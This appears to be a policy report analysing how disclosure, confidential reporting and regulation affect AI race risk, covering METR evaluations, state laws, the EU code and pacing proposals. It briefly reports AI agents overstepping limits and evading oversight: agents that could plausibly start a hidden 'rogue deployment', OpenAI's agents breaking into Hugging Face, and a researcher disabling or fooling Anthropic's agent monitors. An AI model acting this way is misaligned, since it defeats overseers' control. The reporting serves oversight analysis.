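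Rivals who judge a company by its released models may therefore be wrong about where it stands. Suppose enmity is 1 and a leader with a capability of 1.2 believes its rival is at 0.8, when the rival has secretly reached 1.1. The leader sets its safety at 0.4. If the rival knows about the mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 0.3, so the risk is about 70%. If the leader had known the rival's true capability, it would have cut its safety to 0.1, and the risk would have been 90%. Underestimating the rival makes the leader lose here, but it also lowers the risk. Overestimating a rival raises the risk, as in the American fear of a missile gap.

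Developers are also unsure about their own capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. This uncertainty is still far from the no-information condition, since Anthropic plainly knows that it is one of the strongest competitors.

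The basic race is safer when developers don't know their own capability, but this is a poor reason to test AI systems less, because the same tests often show how dangerous a system is.

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it has seen more of the field than any single competitor. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. These headline conclusions cover the companies as a group, so the public can learn what the strongest internal models can do without any company learning how far it is from its rivals.

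### What rivals learn

The models give different answers for four kinds of information.

| What rivals learn | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|
| Capability level | higher when the race is close and hostile, often lower when the gap is wide |
| Speed of progress | unclear, since it both predicts the future gap and shows whether a company is holding back |
| Safety practice | usually lower, especially if it shows that a trailing team is careful |
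| A decision to pause | lower if rivals believe it and would respond with restraint |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, either secrecy or openness about capability levels can be safer, depending on μ and enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI companies, so the model can't show whether a law should make them publish test scores.

**Speed of progress** is harder to classify. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, described METR's main finding to a House of Commons committee in a December letter. On tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were probably getting better about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but with substantial uncertainty.

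A rival could conclude that it is about to fall far behind, which in the basic race would let the leader be more careful. The rival could also conclude that AI can double the pace of research and try to do the same itself. Anthropic let METR publish the figure but redacted evidence that it said could help other developers. The redactions may keep rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but rivals can still take encouragement from the figure.

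Teams in the basic race can't see each other's **safety practices**. Suppose one team can permanently commit to complete safety in a way its rival can check. The table uses the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Who commits to complete safety | Who wins | Disaster risk | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | leader | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
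| Leader only | second team | 10% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Second team only | leader | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the leader commits, the second team needs to give up only slightly more than 0.1 of its safety to win. The leader loses the race but is still better off, because its rival's AI will probably work. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that when one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can gain (summarised in UChicago Harris, 2026).

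A commitment by the leader is not always helpful, though. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the leader would have won with a safety level of 0.8. If it commits to complete safety, the second team overtakes it at just under 0.6, and the risk doubles from 20% to about 40%. In general, the leader gains by committing alone only if

(1 − e)(1 − Δ) > Δ/e

At an enmity of 0.5, this means a lead of less than 0.2.

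A commitment by the second team works better. The leader can then be fully safe and still win, whatever the size of its lead. The second team also gains, as long as enmity is below 1 and the leader would otherwise have reduced its safety. This suggests that proof of careful conduct is most useful from the companies just behind the leader, although the leader usually gets the public attention.

**A decision to pause** is useful to rivals only if they can respond to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A statement like this doesn't tell a competitor how long the pause will last or whether it covers every project. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a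 firm already inclined to stop needs to know both before it can safely follow.

### Why a confidential report differs from publication

Rivals can read whatever a company publishes, but a regulator or evaluator can learn the same facts without passing them on. Confidential reporting therefore leaves the race in the private-information condition. It also lets the regulator enforce a minimum level of safety, which changes the race much more than disclosure does.

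Suppose there are two teams, with enmity at 1, and a regulator makes sure that neither goes below a safety level f. If capabilities are public, the second team drops to the minimum, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader only has to match the score that the second team can reach there, so its safety is

Δ + f

up to a maximum of 1. In the running example with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, a minimum of 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.9.

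If capabilities are private, teams with a capability below f stay at the minimum. Above it, the earlier condition s = x(1 − s′) still holds, but the solution now has to start from s = f at x = f. This gives

s(x) = x/2 + f²/(2x)

again up to 1. A team at 1.2 goes only from 0.60 to 0.70, because it was already above the minimum and its weaker rivals were not all cutting as deeply as they could. Averaged over all draws at μ = 2, the risks are as follows.

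| Minimum safety | Disaster risk, private information | Disaster risk, public information |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 3% |

Without a minimum, secrecy between the teams is safer. Once the regulator enforces a minimum above about 0.13, public information is safer, because the minimum prevents the extreme cuts that make close races so dangerous. So the case for keeping rivals in the dark is strongest where there is no effective regulation, and it weakens as enforcement improves. (These figures are for maximum enmity and two teams, and the order may differ elsewhere.)

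The regulator's minimum safety level has to apply to every serious competitor. If the minimum of 0.5 applied only to the leader, with a capability of 1.2, the rival, with a capability of 0.8, could win with a safety level of about 0.1, and the risk would rise from 60% to 90%. If it applied only to the rival, the leader could have a safety level of 0.9, the same as if it applied to both. A national rule that binds the leading companies but not a foreign company close behind them could therefore increase the risk in this model.

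A confidential report also has no effect on the race if nobody acts on it, because rivals learn nothing and the company has no new reason to be careful. Enforcement requires a regulator to judge how safe a project is, which is far harder in practice than reading off a value of s. During METR's spring exercise, one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, although current models would have found this very hard. A written report from the company might not have revealed the weakness.

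Anthropic and the UK committee disagree about whether information withheld from the public should also be withheld from the committee. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for METR's unredacted report on the company's research. White refused because the missing material "could accelerate other AI developers", and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is no reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The race models support Byrne's position as long as the committee can keep the material secret. But the committee can only scrutinise, so the benefit would depend on what Parliament or the government did with the information.

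### How soon to disclose

Disclosure rules can often let companies delay reporting their capabilities, but information about their conduct needs to come out promptly. Once a company has replaced a model, rivals learn little about the current gap from an account of what the old one could do. News that a company has broken an agreement to pace is useful only if others get it early enough to respond, because pacing breaks down in Fudenberg and Koh's model when a firm can race undetected for too long.

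Current reports are slow by this standard. Anthropic's August risk report described the situation on 15 July. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered February and March and came out on 19 May. As research speeds up, reports published with the same delay also miss more progress. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the earlier rate, a one-month-old report misses as much progress as a two-month-old report did before.

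Scientists may also become less open just as openness starts to matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union published important results on nuclear fission in open journals, but that American scientists began to conceal their findings around 1940, as a bomb began to look achievable. A disclosure rule that relies on goodwill may therefore stop working in the late, decisive part of a race, when teams have the most reason to cut safety.

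### State laws and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It deals mainly with safety practices and divides the information developers must disclose between two audiences.

- **The public** gets a safety framework from each large developer, and a report on each new frontier model by the time the developer deploys it.
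- **The state's Office of Emergency Services** gets summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law exempts the confidential reports from public-records requests. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

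This division mostly fits the race models. The public part is about precautions, and the information on hidden AI models goes only to the state. But a quarterly summary is too slow to support pacing, and it covers risk rather than how fast a company is moving. The law also sets no common minimum level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can change its framework if it publishes its reasons, so rivals can't treat the framework as an irrevocable commitment.

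New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Faster incident reports help a regulator notice a failure, but they give it little information about a company that is racing without any incidents, which is the case that matters for an agreement to pace development.

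The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Companies can use its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

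The code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This forecast is what a close rival would most like to know, so reporting it to a regulator is much safer than publishing it on a company's website.

The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 does not give California these powers. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for them, and they make the European system the closest of the three to an enforced minimum. However, the duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. A developer that uses its strongest model only inside its American offices may escape them, even though the model can still speed up its research.

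### Company frameworks that depend on rivals

Some companies account for rivals' behaviour in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

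If rivals notice such a clause and would rather stay careful, it is a mild version of the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that cuts its safeguards knows that others may follow. If rivals have already decided to race, the clause only permits one more step in the undercutting that Armstrong and colleagues describe. In both cases, OpenAI needs to know what safeguards its rivals use. If it underestimates those safeguards, it may relax its own for no reason, and a rival with a similar clause could then relax its safeguards in response. The promise to confirm and announce the change should make such a mistake less likely.

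Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also depends on rivals' capabilities. In the version it adopted in February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development when the risk is serious and it believes it has a significant lead. Like the leader's safety in the public-information race, this commitment fails when the race is close.

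The commitment also requires Anthropic to know whether it is ahead, but the best evidence is inside other companies. Under secrecy, two companies with policies like this might both fail to slow down because each overestimates the other's hidden models, or both slow down because each overestimates its own lead. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell them who was ahead, but in a close race that information might release both from their commitments.

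### Evaluators inside companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps towards slower AI development. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

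Amodei calls the first step, access for outside evaluators, the key to verifying any pacing commitment. He compares it to bank supervision, where officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access is permanent.

The terms of review have already changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered part of the August report under an older arrangement. The reviewers saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive internal data and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted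 material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators can make pacing easier to sustain, but this works only if the evaluators' information reaches the rival. If an evaluator learns that the company that hired it is secretly accelerating but can tell only that company, the rival still responds too late, and secret racing is as attractive as before. The evaluator would only need to report, at short intervals, whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace. The rival could act on that report without learning how capable the company is or how large the gap is.

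Evaluators at a single company can't support this kind of agreement. Anthropic's rivals may be able to check whether it is pacing, but Anthropic can't check them and would have to trust them. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a way to avoid this problem. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, the other developers are told, and they pause related work too. In one version, they all hire the same auditor. The notice reveals that a competitor has reached a dangerous capability, which in the basic race model could make the others hurry. The scheme tries to prevent this by requiring everyone to pause after a notice, so it depends on the others being bound to stop.

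### Proposals for pacing

In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Proposals differ on what to limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, and suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start. Such a limit requires regulators to measure capability levels, which Kinniment and colleagues find is increasingly difficult. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* raises the question of how anyone would know that a company had reached the point where it had agreed to stop.

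The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies to regulate themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six firms signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

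A company's board can use an internal audit to check whether staff follow the rules, but the audit gives rivals no reason to hold back unless someone outside the company can vouch for the result. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord also includes external audits, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Binding rules with outside audits would come much closer to the enforced minimum in the model.

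*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements. The elements differ in what they would disclose and in what the models imply about them.

| Element | Main information it needs | What the models suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | danger of each model | helps if a regulator can act on the result |
| Testing and auditing | capability and safety practice | safest if detailed capability results stay confidential |
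| Embedded evaluators | conduct inside the company | supports restraint if rivals learn of violations quickly |
| Speed limits on AI that improves itself | speed of progress | needs frequent checks at every competitor |
| Pacing | speed compared with safety | works only if the risk or the threat of a response is large enough |

Karpf asks why the industry, and Amodei in particular, should be trusted to set its own pace, given that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. The models partly support this objection. A common speed limit benefits the leader by preserving its lead, while the companies behind it give up their chance to catch up. Those companies might still accept the limit if they expected a dangerous race without it, but they would have good reason to want someone other than the leader to set it and check compliance. A self-interested motive doesn't make the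 proposal wrong, though. In the commitment example above, both teams gain when the second shows that it is careful.

China is the hardest case for all of these plans. A limit that slows American companies but not a close Chinese rival resembles the minimum that applies only to the leader, which raised the risk in the example. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it wouldn't show whether either side was racing. IFP recommends that the two governments use their talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying each other's conduct. Until such methods exist, an international agreement would require the two governments to trust each other, and trust is probably lowest between them.

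### Should developers publish what their strongest models can do?

The case against publication is strongest when the leading companies are nearly tied and hostile to each other. In the running example, risk is highest when only one company publishes. Detailed evidence can also make rivals more capable, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. That danger is real, even though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy.

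One argument for publication is that it can correct false beliefs. A company that can't see its rivals' internal models may overestimate them, as the United States did with Soviet missiles, and cut back on safety needlessly. Secrecy also protects companies that break their promises, and it makes it hard for voters and legislators to judge whether the existing rules are adequate.

Partial disclosure can combine the disadvantages of disclosure and secrecy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Rivals now have an alarming number and little evidence to check it, so each can interpret it according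 to its existing fears.

A regulator might try to correct only companies' dangerous mistakes about the race, for example by announcing when one company was too far ahead to catch. This would make a lopsided race safer, but companies would soon learn to take the regulator's silence as a sign that the race was close. A fixed schedule of statements about companies' conduct avoids this problem, because the regulator or evaluator would publish each statement on schedule regardless of the gap between companies.

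The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to capability levels and technical methods, while the arguments about broken promises apply to conduct. A rule could therefore let regulators see unreleased capabilities in confidence and ensure that everyone quickly learns whether each company is keeping its commitments. This separation fails for speed of progress, because confirming that a company is pacing its progress reveals something about its speed, which a company that expects to overtake the leader will want to hide.
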